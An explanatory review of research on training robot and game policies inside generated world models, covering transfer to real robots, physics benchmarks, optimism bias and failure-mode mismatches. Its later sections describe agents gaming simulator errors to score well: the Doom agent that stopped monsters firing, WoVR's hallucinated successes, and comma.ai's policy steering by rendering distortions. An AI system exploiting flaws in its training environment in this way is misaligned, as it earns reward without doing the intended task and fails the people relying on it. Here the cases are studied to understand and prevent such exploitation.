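Practising in any of the generated worlds improved on imitation alone, but the gains varied widely between models. The best ones delivered roughly 72% of the gain from practising in RoboTwin on the bell task and 66% on the bottle task. The smallest gains, of a point or two, may not be real, because Jin and colleagues trained each policy once and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation episodes, which inflates the scores.

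They also repeated the training with two other reward models: an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and a measure of how closely the image resembled a picture of the goal. WoVR still scored highest on the bell task and Ctrl-World on the bottle task. But with the vision-language model, the bell scores for Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and RoboScape fell by about 13 points. World-Gymnast used a similar reward model, so a better one might have improved its results.

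The programmed simulator came out ahead in WorldArena 2.0 but mostly lost in World-Gymnast. This is because WorldArena 2.0 used RoboTwin as both a training ground and the test, so a policy trained there faced no gap between the two. World-Gymnast's simulator, SIMPLER, had to stand in for a real kitchen. For a real robot, RoboTwin's 87.3% is best read as the score a policy might reach after training in a perfect world model, since nobody can practise inside an exact copy of reality.

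Jin and colleagues also tested three of these policies on a real two-armed robot, giving each ten attempts to lift a bottle. The imitation policy scored 10%, the one trained in WoVR 25%, and the one trained in Ctrl-World 30%. These scores measure progress through reaching, grasping and lifting, so a policy can score points without lifting the bottle. Like the World-Gymnast results, they favor training in a world model, but ten attempts per policy are too few to tell how large the gain is.

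### Where transfer failed

A further test in WorldArena 2.0 went much worse. Jin and colleagues used six video models to generate demonstrations, trained policies on them, and ran the policies on the real robot. Each model's policies had ten attempts at pouring water and ten at wiping a table. By the researchers' figures, the policies succeeded in 7 of 120 attempts, and four of those successes came from one model at pouring water. Policies trained on data from TesserAct, one of the video models, never succeeded on the real robot, though they had succeeded about a third of the time on one RoboTwin task and on a task in LIBERO, another programmed simulator. Zero successes in ten attempts is still compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but chance is a less likely explanation for the low overall success rate.

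Missing touch information is one likely reason. Video can show a sponge touching a table but not how hard it presses, so a model trained only on video lacks that information. Jin and colleagues added tactile sensors to FastWAM, a policy that learns partly by predicting video. On the real robot, successes in 20 attempts rose from 3 to 9 at picking up a potato chip and from 4 to 6 at wiping a table. A slightly too tight grip breaks the chip, so the gain there suggests that video alone leaves out information the policy needs.

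Video can look realistic and still show inaccurate motion. On trajectory accuracy, which measures how closely motion in the generated video follows the reference, Ctrl-World scored 0.48 on RoboTwin scenes. The commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored about 0.12, despite much sharper images. Part of the gap arises because they receive text, which gives them no exact motion to follow. These scores also measure simulators rather than agents, but they are a reason not to judge a training world by its appearance.

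Other kinds of simulated data can fail just as badly. *WCM* (2026) describes a policy that learned by imitation from 16,800 simulated samples but could not grasp any object on the real robot, wherever the researchers placed it. A second policy started from real recordings of picking up a carrot and then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning. It became slightly worse with carrots and much better with other objects. This suggests that some real data has to come first, and that simulated practice can then widen the range of objects the robot can handle.

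### People practising inside the generated world

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), a person does the task in a generated world and the robot learns by imitation. The person watches the generated video and moves a hand-held control device as if the objects were really there, which produces a demonstration without a robot. Each task has its own small world model, trained on about 600 recorded episodes of a robot handling the objects without a fixed goal, which took one person roughly six hours to collect. The model runs at 15 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, and it ran for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down.

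Wang and colleagues then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either all generated, all real, or a mixture. The five tasks were grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips, sweeping up a pile, pushing a T-shaped block on a real robot, and pushing one in a programmed simulator. Scores give partial credit, such as for the number of clips threaded. Each real-robot score is based on ten attempts.

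| Policy | 100% generated demonstrations | 100% real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that generated demonstrations are of similar quality to real ones. The scores support this for Diffusion Policy and ACT, two fairly small policies that learn a task from scratch. But for π0.5, a large pretrained model, training on real demonstrations gave a score almost 16 points higher, and the score generally rose with the share of real data. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that π0.5 was pretrained on real camera images and the generated ones differ from them.

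The world model also saves less robot time than it first appears to. The 600 episodes contain about 120,000 steps. On the mug, rope and sweeping tasks, a demonstration lasted about 100 steps, so 100 real demonstrations would take only about 10,000 steps. The world model is worthwhile if a developer wants many more than 100 demonstrations, or wants to collect them from people who have no robot. Wang and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they added up to 100 generated demonstrations, but they ran that experiment in the programmed simulator.

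### The most recent results

Two newer studies report gains on real robots from reinforcement learning with a world model. In *WoVR+* (2026), a single π0.5 policy learned six tasks, three with one arm and three with two, starting from 100 demonstrations per task. *WoVR+* then used 120 recorded real attempts per task to train one shared world model and the reward models, and the policy practised in the world model with no further robot time. Average success on real robots rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, or from 47 to 67 successes in 120 test attempts (20 per task), and every task improved. By a rough calculation, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 29 percentage points. The method also needed 720 recorded attempts, a substantial amount of robot data that a policy could have learned from directly.

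*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger gain. Its policy learned through reinforcement learning to choose actions whose results match a predicted visual plan, and its average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The unmodified π0.5, a strong existing model, reached 61.4%. The policy started below that level, so only 13.7 points of its 31.7-point gain were an improvement over π0.5.

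Hou and colleagues also list PlayWorld among the systems that improved real-world performance. PlayWorld learns its world model from a robot's own unsupervised play. Outside robot arms, the driver-assistance company comma.ai has trained a driving policy in a learned simulator and used the policy in real cars.

### What the successful cases have in common

The tasks are short. World-Gymnast's simulated attempts last at most 40 steps, and most of the Interactive World Simulator's tasks end within 200 steps, or about 20 seconds. This leaves little time for errors to build up from frame to frame and ruin an attempt. None of these experiments included a long household task.

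The reinforcement learning experiments also began with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations: the Bridge recordings in World-Gymnast, 1,000 expert attempts per policy in WorldArena 2.0, and 100 per task in *WoVR+*. The starting policy does not have to be good at the final task. World-Gymnast's put the eggplant into the sink only 4% of the time in the real kitchen, but it succeeded often enough at related tasks in the generated world to learn from them.

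Finally, the scenes stay close to the world models' training data. AutoEval's tasks come from the same family as the Bridge recordings, and the Interactive World Simulator and *WoVR+* trained their world models on real recordings of the same tasks they tested. Sharma and colleagues say that their method fails when the first image differs greatly from the world model's training data. None of these experiments tested whether practice in a world created from a text prompt, as Genie's can be, helps a real robot.

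## What does an agent absorb from a generated world?

Some policies that practised in generated video then did better on real robots, so they must have learned something there that holds in the real world. But a generated world also contains regularities that don't hold in the real one, and an agent could learn those too.

The regularities an agent absorbs from a generated world fall into three groups. True regularities also hold in reality. For example, a released spoon falls, and a drawer moves along its runners. Conventions come from how people made the source video. The camera stays on the action, kitchens are tidy and well lit, and a cook who reaches for a drawer nearly always gets it open. Errors are regularities that hold in neither reality nor the source video, such as a drawer's contents changing while it is out of view.

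### Why the model doesn't separate them

A video model trains by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to make real footage as probable as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\sum_t \log p_\phi(o_{t+1}\mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

A world model's training loss has one term per frame, and nothing in it records why one frame followed another. Suppose the training footage has 1,000 clips of a hand pulling a drawer handle, and the drawer opens in 998 of them. This is partly because most drawers work and partly because few people upload videos of stuck ones. A model that gives the drawer a 0.998 probability of opening fits the clips perfectly, however common stuck drawers are in real kitchens.

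Errors mostly arise where the footage, or the model's memory of earlier frames, does not determine what comes next. The model still has to generate a frame, so it produces a plausible one, and nothing marks it as a guess. Text prompts add another ambiguity. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a video model makes an apple fall, it is unclear whether the model has captured the scene's dynamics or simply followed a prompt that mentioned falling.

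Reinforcement learning changes a policy only through its scores, so a regularity in the generated world matters if it affects which actions score well. For example, the force needed to open a drawer matters, but the drawer's colour usually doesn't. Imitation learning is less selective because the policy copies every action in the chosen rollouts, including useless ones.

There is direct evidence that agents absorb true regularities. Dreamer 4 obtained more iron pickaxes in real Minecraft after practising in its world model, and World-Gymnast's policy learned to put a real eggplant into a real sink. Almost all the evidence on conventions and errors comes from tests of the simulators, which show only what an agent could learn from them.

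### How accurate is the physics?

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn the laws of motion or imitate their training clips. They built a two-dimensional simulator with simple geometric shapes that produced unlimited footage governed by laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. They trained standard video models on this footage at increasing scale, then tested them on events like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and events outside the training range.

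The models predicted the familiar events perfectly and handled new combinations better as scale increased, but failed outside the training range. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied the closest training example instead of learning general rules. Colour had the most influence on which example they copied, followed by size, velocity and shape. If the training clips contained fast red balls and slow blue squares, for example, such a model would tend to move a blue ball like a blue square.

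These experiments were small and used an earlier generation of models. Fewer events fall outside the training range of a model trained on a vast amount of internet video. But if such a model still copies the closest training example, it will simulate physics best where footage is plentiful, and a heavy pan may move like a light one if the two look alike.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much broader test. It covers eight video models and 40 tasks, from free fall to melting ice. Each task consists of a starting image and a prompt describing the experiment. Each model generated four videos per task, for a total of 1,280 across all the models. Software then tracked the objects and checked their motion against the relevant law.

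The researchers chose relationships that do not depend on the scale of the video. For example, a ball thrown at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ reaches a height $H = v^2\sin^2\theta/2g$ and lands at a distance $R = v^2\sin 2\theta/g$, so

$$\frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1/4, regardless of speed or gravity, and the software can measure both lengths in pixels. Most measurements earn a score of $1/(1+|e|/a)$, where $e$ is the error and $a$ is a tolerance set for each measurement, so an error equal to the tolerance earns half marks. Physics makes up 85% of a video's total score, and visual consistency, judged by a vision-language model, makes up the other 15%. A video that scores below 80 out of 100 on consistency gets no credit for physics.

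The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the worst scored 18.81. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.46. Robotics researchers have used its predecessor as a simulator. Scores varied widely by task. All eight models scored above 93 on showing liquid settle at the same level in connected vessels. On free fall, every video passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.61. Consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, which leaves a physics score of roughly 14 to 17 on a 100-point scale. No model earned any physics credit for a melting ice cube with a stone inside.

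The scoring software seems sound on simple cases, since 480 animations that obeyed the laws averaged 97.53. It is less reliable on real model output, where it ordered pairs of videos as a human rater did 52% of the time, though two human raters agreed only 57% of the time.

Some of the free-fall error could come from the way videos are edited. The test checks whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the elapsed time. Constant slow motion would pass, but footage that speeds up or slows down partway would fail, and such editing is common in online video. The prompts specified that time should pass uniformly, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

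Gao and colleagues did not test Genie, and the models they tested continue an image without taking actions from an agent. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 model configurations on robot scenes and found a similar gap. Happy Horse, a commercial video generator, scored 92 out of 100 for keeping objects' shape, size and material constant, but 12.7 for moving them according to simple physical rules. No model scored above 25.5 on the physical rules.

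How much these errors matter to an agent probably depends on the task. A robot that places vegetables in a sink needs to know that objects stay in a closed gripper and drop when it opens. A robot that catches a falling cup also needs to know when the cup will arrive, and a policy trained on badly timed falls might learn to close the hand too early or too late. This is an inference, since neither study trained an agent.

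### Why a bad action can appear to work

Robot recordings mostly show successes, because operators discard failed attempts or never record them. Yang and colleagues use the term *optimism bias* for the result, a tendency to generate success after an action that should fail. They describe the model's prediction as a product of two parts:

$$p(\text{video}\mid o_0, a)\ \propto\ p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video}\mid o_0)\cdot p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video}\mid o_0, a)$$

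The first part of the model's prediction depends only on the starting image $o_0$, and the second adds the effect of the action $a$. If nearly every training recording that starts with a gripper near a handle ends with an open drawer, the starting image almost determines the predicted outcome. When the gripper closes two centimetres short of the handle, the first part can outweigh the second, and the drawer still opens in the generated video.

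Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain why ordinary training may not correct this. Suppose the recordings contain only one action, $a = \pi(x)$, for each situation $x$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the action, the predictor $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ ignores it and makes the same predictions on the training data. Both therefore have the same training loss, so minimising that loss does not select $f$ over $h$. Xu and colleagues note that a trained network may still learn the effects of actions from related situations.

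Many world models respond weakly to changes in an agent's actions. MiraBench takes an action sequence that succeeds and alters it in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. An AI judge then decides whether the generated video still shows success. Across the six configurations that take motor commands, between 51% and 87% of the altered sequences still appeared to succeed. Models that take text instructions mostly did better, but the text describes the failure, which may give away the outcome.

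Training a world model on more successes can worsen its bias toward showing success. After further training on recordings from one humanoid robot, the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%. But the share of failures it showed as failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, a decline that tests on ordinary tasks alone would have missed.

MiraBench may overstate the bias because it assumes that the altered actions would fail in reality. Xu and colleagues used the same kinds of alteration at various strengths and ran the altered sequences in a programmed simulator. In one set of tasks, 1,196 altered sequences still succeeded and 484 failed.

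The bias remained when Xu and colleagues tested only the confirmed failures. Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts how well they will turn out, scored 79% of the failing sequences above 0.5. Its scores barely separated failures from successes, averaging 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for successful ones. The researchers also tested Ctrl-World on a real robot arm after further training on successful demonstrations alone. Human raters judged that 8 of its 15 videos of failing actions showed success.

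Xu and colleagues then trained the models on altered sequences with their true outcomes, including those that still succeeded, a method they call CureWM. For Ctrl-World, the raters' count fell from 8 of 15 to none. For Cosmos Policy, the share of failures with high scores fell to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. CureWM worked better than adding the same number of failures from a policy's own attempts. The average score gap between successful and failing sequences was 0.124 with altered sequences and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. One possible reason is that an altered sequence matches a successful one up to the moment of the change, so comparing the two shows which action changed the outcome.

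The repair made some results worse. The main repaired version of Cosmos Policy wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. In a simulated kitchen, a version trained on failed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 of 30. A model can also look less optimistic just because it predicts failure more often. On one set of longer tasks, Cosmos Policy gave a high score to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a low score to over 99% of successes.

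The earlier drawer example shows how optimism bias could affect training with GRPO. Of eight attempts, three should succeed and five should fail. If the world model shows four of the failures as successes, the group has seven successes and one failure. Each apparent success then gets an advantage of about +0.35, and the remaining failure gets about −2.47. Training therefore reinforces the four bad attempts as strongly as the three good ones.

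None of these studies trained a policy in an optimistic world and then checked whether it learned the bad actions. Results on real robots suggest that the optimistic bias does not cancel the benefits of practice. In WorldArena 2.0, practice in a version of Ctrl-World improved a policy's score on a real robot, though the test was small.

### WorldFailBench: do generated failures match real ones?

A world model could get a policy's overall success rate right and still show it failing in the wrong ways. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven robot world models for this. It ran the same policy from the same starting image in each world model and in a reference environment, then compared how the policy failed. The 6,900 reference attempts came from two programmed simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and a real humanoid robot, the G1. The policies stayed fixed throughout.

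Before testing, Zhang and colleagues trained every world model further on expert demonstrations from each platform. Two AI models then judged whether each generated attempt succeeded, and an expert settled their disagreements. Two other experts labelled each failure by type and by the step at which the attempt went wrong, such as grasping or placing. A planning failure means the robot chose the wrong object or the wrong order of steps, while an execution failure means it tried the right thing but, for example, dropped the object.

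The table shows results for five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks. The two correlations measure whether differences between policies in the reference environment also appear in the generated world. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The middle column gives the average error in how often each type of failure occurs. The first row compares two runs of RoboTwin, which shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

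| Where the policies ran | Correlation of success rates | Error in failure types (percentage points) | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.94 | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 15.9 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 18.4 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | 21.1 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 23.6 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | 33.5 | −0.05 |
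| DreamDojo | −0.31 | 22.4 | −0.12 |

DW05 ranked the policies by success rate most accurately, but even it gave almost no information about where each policy tends to fail. In one task, a robot had to arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference attempts and at placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo's generated world, those figures were 6% and 46%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the point at which a policy stops working. They moved, turned or resized one object in small steps until they found neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They settled on 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and remeasured the success rates with new attempts. For each pair, they checked whether the policy did worse in the harder setting when run in the world model.

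The best models correctly predicted whether a policy's success rate would rise or fall for 68.5% of changes in position, 59.0% of changes in orientation and 75.8% of changes in size. A second set of RoboTwin runs agreed with the first 95% to 100% of the time. The models also understated the size of the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one example, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models showed the policy improving, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of 20 percentage points.

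Some of these errors are pessimistic. A model also understates the effect of a change if it shows the policy failing in both settings, which happened often in LIBERO. There, no model got the direction of the effect right in more than 17.5% of cases for any type of change. In one LIBERO task, the policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of reference attempts, but in 98% to 100% of the attempts generated by DreamDojo. WorldFailBench therefore gives better evidence that world models misrepresent failure than that they always understate it.

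On the real humanoid, the world models misjudged how often each type of failure occurred by 9 to 24 points on average. The real attempts were not repeated, so it is unclear how much of this error was due to chance. A2World was the most accurate model for sweeping up trash, and GE-Sim was the most accurate for collecting clothes.

Zhang and colleagues measured only simulators, and they leave to future work whether more accurate failures would improve training. More accurate failures probably would help. If a policy actually struggles to grasp the small block, but in the generated world it struggles mainly to place it, reinforcement learning will mostly improve the placing. And if the policy succeeds equally often there whichever way the bottle faces, it gets no extra reward for adjusting its grip.

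### What could an agent learn from a world that forgets?

No experiment described here shows how a world model's short memory, such as Genie 3's one minute, affects an agent, so what follows is inference from how the models work.

Suppose an agent sees a spoon in the left-hand drawer, leaves to fetch a bowl, and needs the spoon three minutes later. In a real kitchen, the spoon is almost certainly still there. In a generated kitchen, the model no longer has the frames that showed the spoon, so it fills the drawer with whatever a drawer usually contains. If the chance of a spoon there is 35%, and the chance of one in any other drawer is 30%, remembering the right drawer improves the agent's chance of finding a spoon by only 5 percentage points, compared with about 70 in the real kitchen. The generated kitchen therefore gives the agent almost no reward for remembering where things are.

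The agent might then learn habits that suit a simulator with limited memory. It could keep the spoon in its gripper, leave drawers open so that their contents stay in view, or rush to finish before the memory runs out. It could also exploit the simulator's errors by looking away from a drawer and back until the drawer holds what it wants. The habit of looking again might help in reality, because an agent that rechecks a drawer before relying on it would cope better in a home where other people move things.

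A generated world that doesn't update what is off camera raises a safety problem. An agent could leave a pan on the heat, return ten minutes later, and find it exactly as before. It would never experience the consequence that makes leaving the pan dangerous. Liu and colleagues mention one system, LiveWorld, that does update what is out of sight.

How much of this happens depends on the training. If every attempt lasts 20 seconds, the agent never sees the world become inconsistent, so it doesn't pick up bad habits, but it also learns nothing about longer tasks. Some policies choose their actions from the current camera image alone, so they could not remember the spoon even in a perfect simulator. The risk is greatest for agents that have a long memory and practise long tasks. A policy that started from human demonstrations might keep some sensible habits, since the people who recorded the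 demonstrations knew that spoons stay where they are.

### Simulated people

A generated world can contain people who walk, turn their heads and step out of the way. In a model like Genie, the network that generates the scenery also generates these people, with no separate program controlling them. A person's next movement is whatever looks likely given the recent frames, the agent's action and the prompt. A character therefore has no stored goal or opinion of the agent beyond what those frames and the prompt imply. If the agent blocks a character's path and comes back two minutes later, the character may not react to what happened, or may have been replaced by a different one. This is consistent with DeepMind's warnings about scenes with several agents.

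None of the studies above measured how accurately generated people react, or what an agent learns from them. The likely effects depend on what the source video shows. An agent could learn useful general expectations, such as that people look where they are going and that a person holding out a hand probably wants to be given something. A driving agent could learn that pedestrians near a crossing often step into the road.

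But the people in the footage mostly react to other people, or to the person holding the camera. Video of someone reacting to a robot arm in their own kitchen is scarce, so the model would have to base that reaction on similar scenes. It might show someone calmly reaching past the arm, when a real person might freeze or grab it. Success bias could also distort handovers. If nearly every recorded handover ends with the other person holding the cup, the model may show the cup changing hands even when the robot lets go too soon. An agent trained there could learn to let go as soon as a hand comes near, and drop hot coffee on a real person.

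Typed events, which Genie 3 and Genie 4 accept, don't fully solve this. A designer can type that a child runs into the road, and the agent can practise braking. But the text makes the child appear, whatever the agent is doing. Real pedestrians respond to how a car approaches, and may wait if it is fast or step out if it slows down. An agent that meets only typed pedestrians could learn to react to people without learning that its own driving affects what they do.

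## How do agents exploit a simulator's errors?

An agent can pick up an error from a generated world even when its training doesn't push it to look for one. Suppose that in 1% of simulated attempts, the gripper twitches beside the drawer handle and the drawer slides open without contact. If the designers keep the successful attempts and train the policy once to imitate them, a few of the examples will contain the twitch, and the policy will twitch slightly more often.

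Repeating the process can make the twitch far more common. Suppose a proper pull opens the drawer in 40% of attempts, while the twitch always works. Keeping only the successes multiplies the odds of a twitch by 1/0.4, or 2.5, in every round. Twitches rise from 1% of attempts to about 2.5% after one round, 50% after five and 99% after ten. They spread because they score better than the skill the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, though it calculates its updates differently.

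Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a world model by relying on the model's errors, and so does worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

The example exaggerates how quickly this happens, because the policy would also get better at pulling, and the twitch would lose its advantage as the two success rates converged. A policy that never twitches can't be rewarded for twitching, so starting from human demonstrations gives some protection.

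### Why training finds the errors

A world model is most accurate in situations that resemble its training recordings. As the policy changes during training, it reaches situations that are rare in those recordings, where the model's predictions are less reliable. The policy learns to avoid errors that make a task look too hard, because they lower its score, and to return to errors that make a task look too easy.

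Picking the policy that scores best in the model inflates its score, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose ten versions of a policy all open the real drawer 40% of the time, and the model's estimate of each version's success rate is off by a random amount, typically about 10 percentage points. The version that looks best in the model will score about 55% there, on average, although it is no better than the others.

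Longer rollouts contain more errors for a policy to exploit. If a model generates eight frames at a time and has a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each batch, a 128-frame rollout has a 15% chance of at least one, and a 512-frame rollout has a 47% chance. The true chance for long rollouts is probably higher, because errors also accumulate from frame to frame. Most mistakes will spoil an attempt, but a few helpful ones are enough for the policy to exploit.

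### The Doom agent that stopped monsters from firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the case that later work on model exploitation still cites. The task is set in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, where monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive attempts exceeds 750.

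Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 attempts at the game by a player that moved at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. The second network could then replace the game, because it generated what happened next and its predictions of the player's death determined the score. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the values that kept the player alive longest in the learned world. They then ran the policy in the real game.

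In early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber, an agent trained in a learned model of Doom found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually visit states far from the model's training data. That data came from a random player that survived only about 210 steps on average, so it probably included few long, skilful games.

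Ha and Schmidhuber's agent also had the unusual advantage of receiving the world model's hidden state, the internal memory from which the model computes the next frame. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen. Dreamer 4's policy can also use its world model's internal information. An agent that receives only frames, such as SIMA 2 in a Genie 3 world, cannot read the model's memory, but it can still learn which movements trigger an error.

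Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the learned world to make its errors harder to exploit. Their network predicts several possible next moments, each with a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the program chooses among them. The usual method raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at temperature 1, it has a 16% chance at temperature 1.3 and about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance at 0.1.

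The table shows average scores and the spread between attempts. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in the learned world at each temperature, then tested it in 100 attempts at the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned world | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
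| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | none | 210 ± 108 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned world did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. At temperature 0.10, the agent didn't need a trick to survive because the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost every policy survived, so training did not favor policies that could dodge.

Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks less reliable. A movement that extinguished a fireball in one attempt might fail in the next, but dodging still worked under many variations. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the learned one, where fireballs moved more erratically and the player sometimes died for no visible reason.

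Raising the randomness to 1.30 lowered the average real score to 753, barely above the threshold, because an agent learns little in a world where death is largely a matter of luck. The spread of real scores also fell, from 556 to 139, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a sign of a less risky strategy.

Scores in the learned world fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a designer relying on them would have chosen 0.10, the setting with the worst score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing each agent there, which was easy because the real game was itself software.

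### WoVR: success in the model without success outside it

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in robot policies. It focuses mainly on hallucinated success, such as a generated video of a gripper lifting a banana when the same actions would miss it in reality. *WoVR+* is the follow-up.

Jiang and colleagues found that errors build up over longer rollouts. On a standard measure of visual difference from the true footage, their own model's error roughly doubled, from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. The error of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 rose from 0.164 to 0.315.

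The researchers then trained policies in the world model and tested them in LIBERO, which stood in for reality. The success rate in the world model kept rising during training while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. A world model that was just too lenient would overstate the policy's success from the start, so a gap that widens during training is better evidence of exploitation than a constant one. Jiang and colleagues do not identify a particular trick like the vanishing fireballs, so it isn't clear what the policy had learned to do.

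The researchers made two main changes to the training. First, partway through, they ran the improved policy in LIBERO for 1,000 attempts and trained the world model further on the results, after which the policy's success rates in the world model and in LIBERO moved closer together. Second, they started some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually failed, so the world model had fewer frames to generate before that point and less time to go wrong.

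The table shows average success on two sets of LIBERO tasks. Each policy started from a single demonstration per task.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained once, on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained once, on 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| World model updated, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
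| Both changes | 82.5% |

The first and last versions in the table differ by 32.5 points, and 25.8 of those points came from practice in a world model that never changed. Exploitation therefore reduced the benefit of practice in this test but did not cancel it. The result was also 5 points higher when the last 1,000 of the 2,500 attempts used as data came from the improved policy rather than the starting one.

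In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested WoVR with a fixed world model, training each policy for 200 steps. Success on LIBERO's Object tasks rose from 36.3% to 49.6%, whereas Jiang and colleagues' own version with a fixed world model reached 76.2% from almost the same starting point. Differences in training length could explain much of the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat the larger gain as typical.

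Long tasks were harder. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a video model, raised success on the Object tasks from 36.4% to 65.4% but left success at 13.8% on LIBERO's long tasks, where WoVR reached 35.8%. These weaker results are consistent with errors accumulating until a rollout stops providing useful feedback, although the starting policy's low success rate would also have left GRPO little to learn from.

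Jiang and colleagues also tested their policies on two real robot arms, with 90 attempts per policy on each arm. On the more precise arm, a Franka Panda, the starting policy succeeded 51.1% of the time, the WMPO policy 64.5% and the WoVR policy 80.0%. On the less precise AgileX Piper, the rates were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMPO gained little on the Piper because of hallucination. But WoVR also gained less on the Piper, so the arm's imprecision may be part of the reason.

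### comma.ai: a shortcut in the picture

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even when it isn't trained on a reward. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a case from comma.ai, where the policy learns to imitate human driving inside a simulator. A policy that learns only from recordings rarely sees how to recover after drifting out of position, because human drivers seldom drift far. In the simulator, the policy makes its own mistakes, and a second model supplies the action that would return the car to the human driver's path.

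comma.ai built two such simulators. The first is not a learned world model. It takes a recorded camera image, estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and redraws the scene from a slightly different position. The redrawing leaves visible distortions, which grow as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route. Goff and colleagues report that the policy exploited this link to predict the action it was supposed to take, which they call "cheating" or shortcut learning. In effect, such a policy can steer by the distortions instead of the lane markings, but a real camera doesn't produce those distortions.

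To discourage a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, researchers added noise during training, which limited the information its image-processing network could pass on to roughly 700 bits. Faint traces of the simulator are then less likely to reach the part of the policy that steers. The researchers do not report results without the limit, so its effect is unknown.

The second simulator is a learned world model, trained on up to 400,000 one-minute driving clips. It receives frames from the past two seconds and from a later moment in the recording, so the generated drive has to end up there. This model also makes errors. When the researchers commanded a half-metre drift to one side, the generated video showed a smaller one. A policy trained on such video could misjudge its position in the lane, but Goff and colleagues do not report that theirs did. Their remark about cheating concerns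 only the redrawing simulator.

The table compares policies trained on recordings alone and in each simulator. The lane tests took place in MetaDrive, a programmed driving simulator.

| Measure | Recordings only | Redrawn images | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Prediction error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
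| Share of driving time engaged on real roads | not reported | 27.63% | 29.92% |
| Share of distance engaged on real roads | not reported | 48.10% | 52.49% |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives but failed most of the driving tests. How closely a policy matches a human's next action is therefore a poor guide to how well it drives once its own actions affect what it sees.

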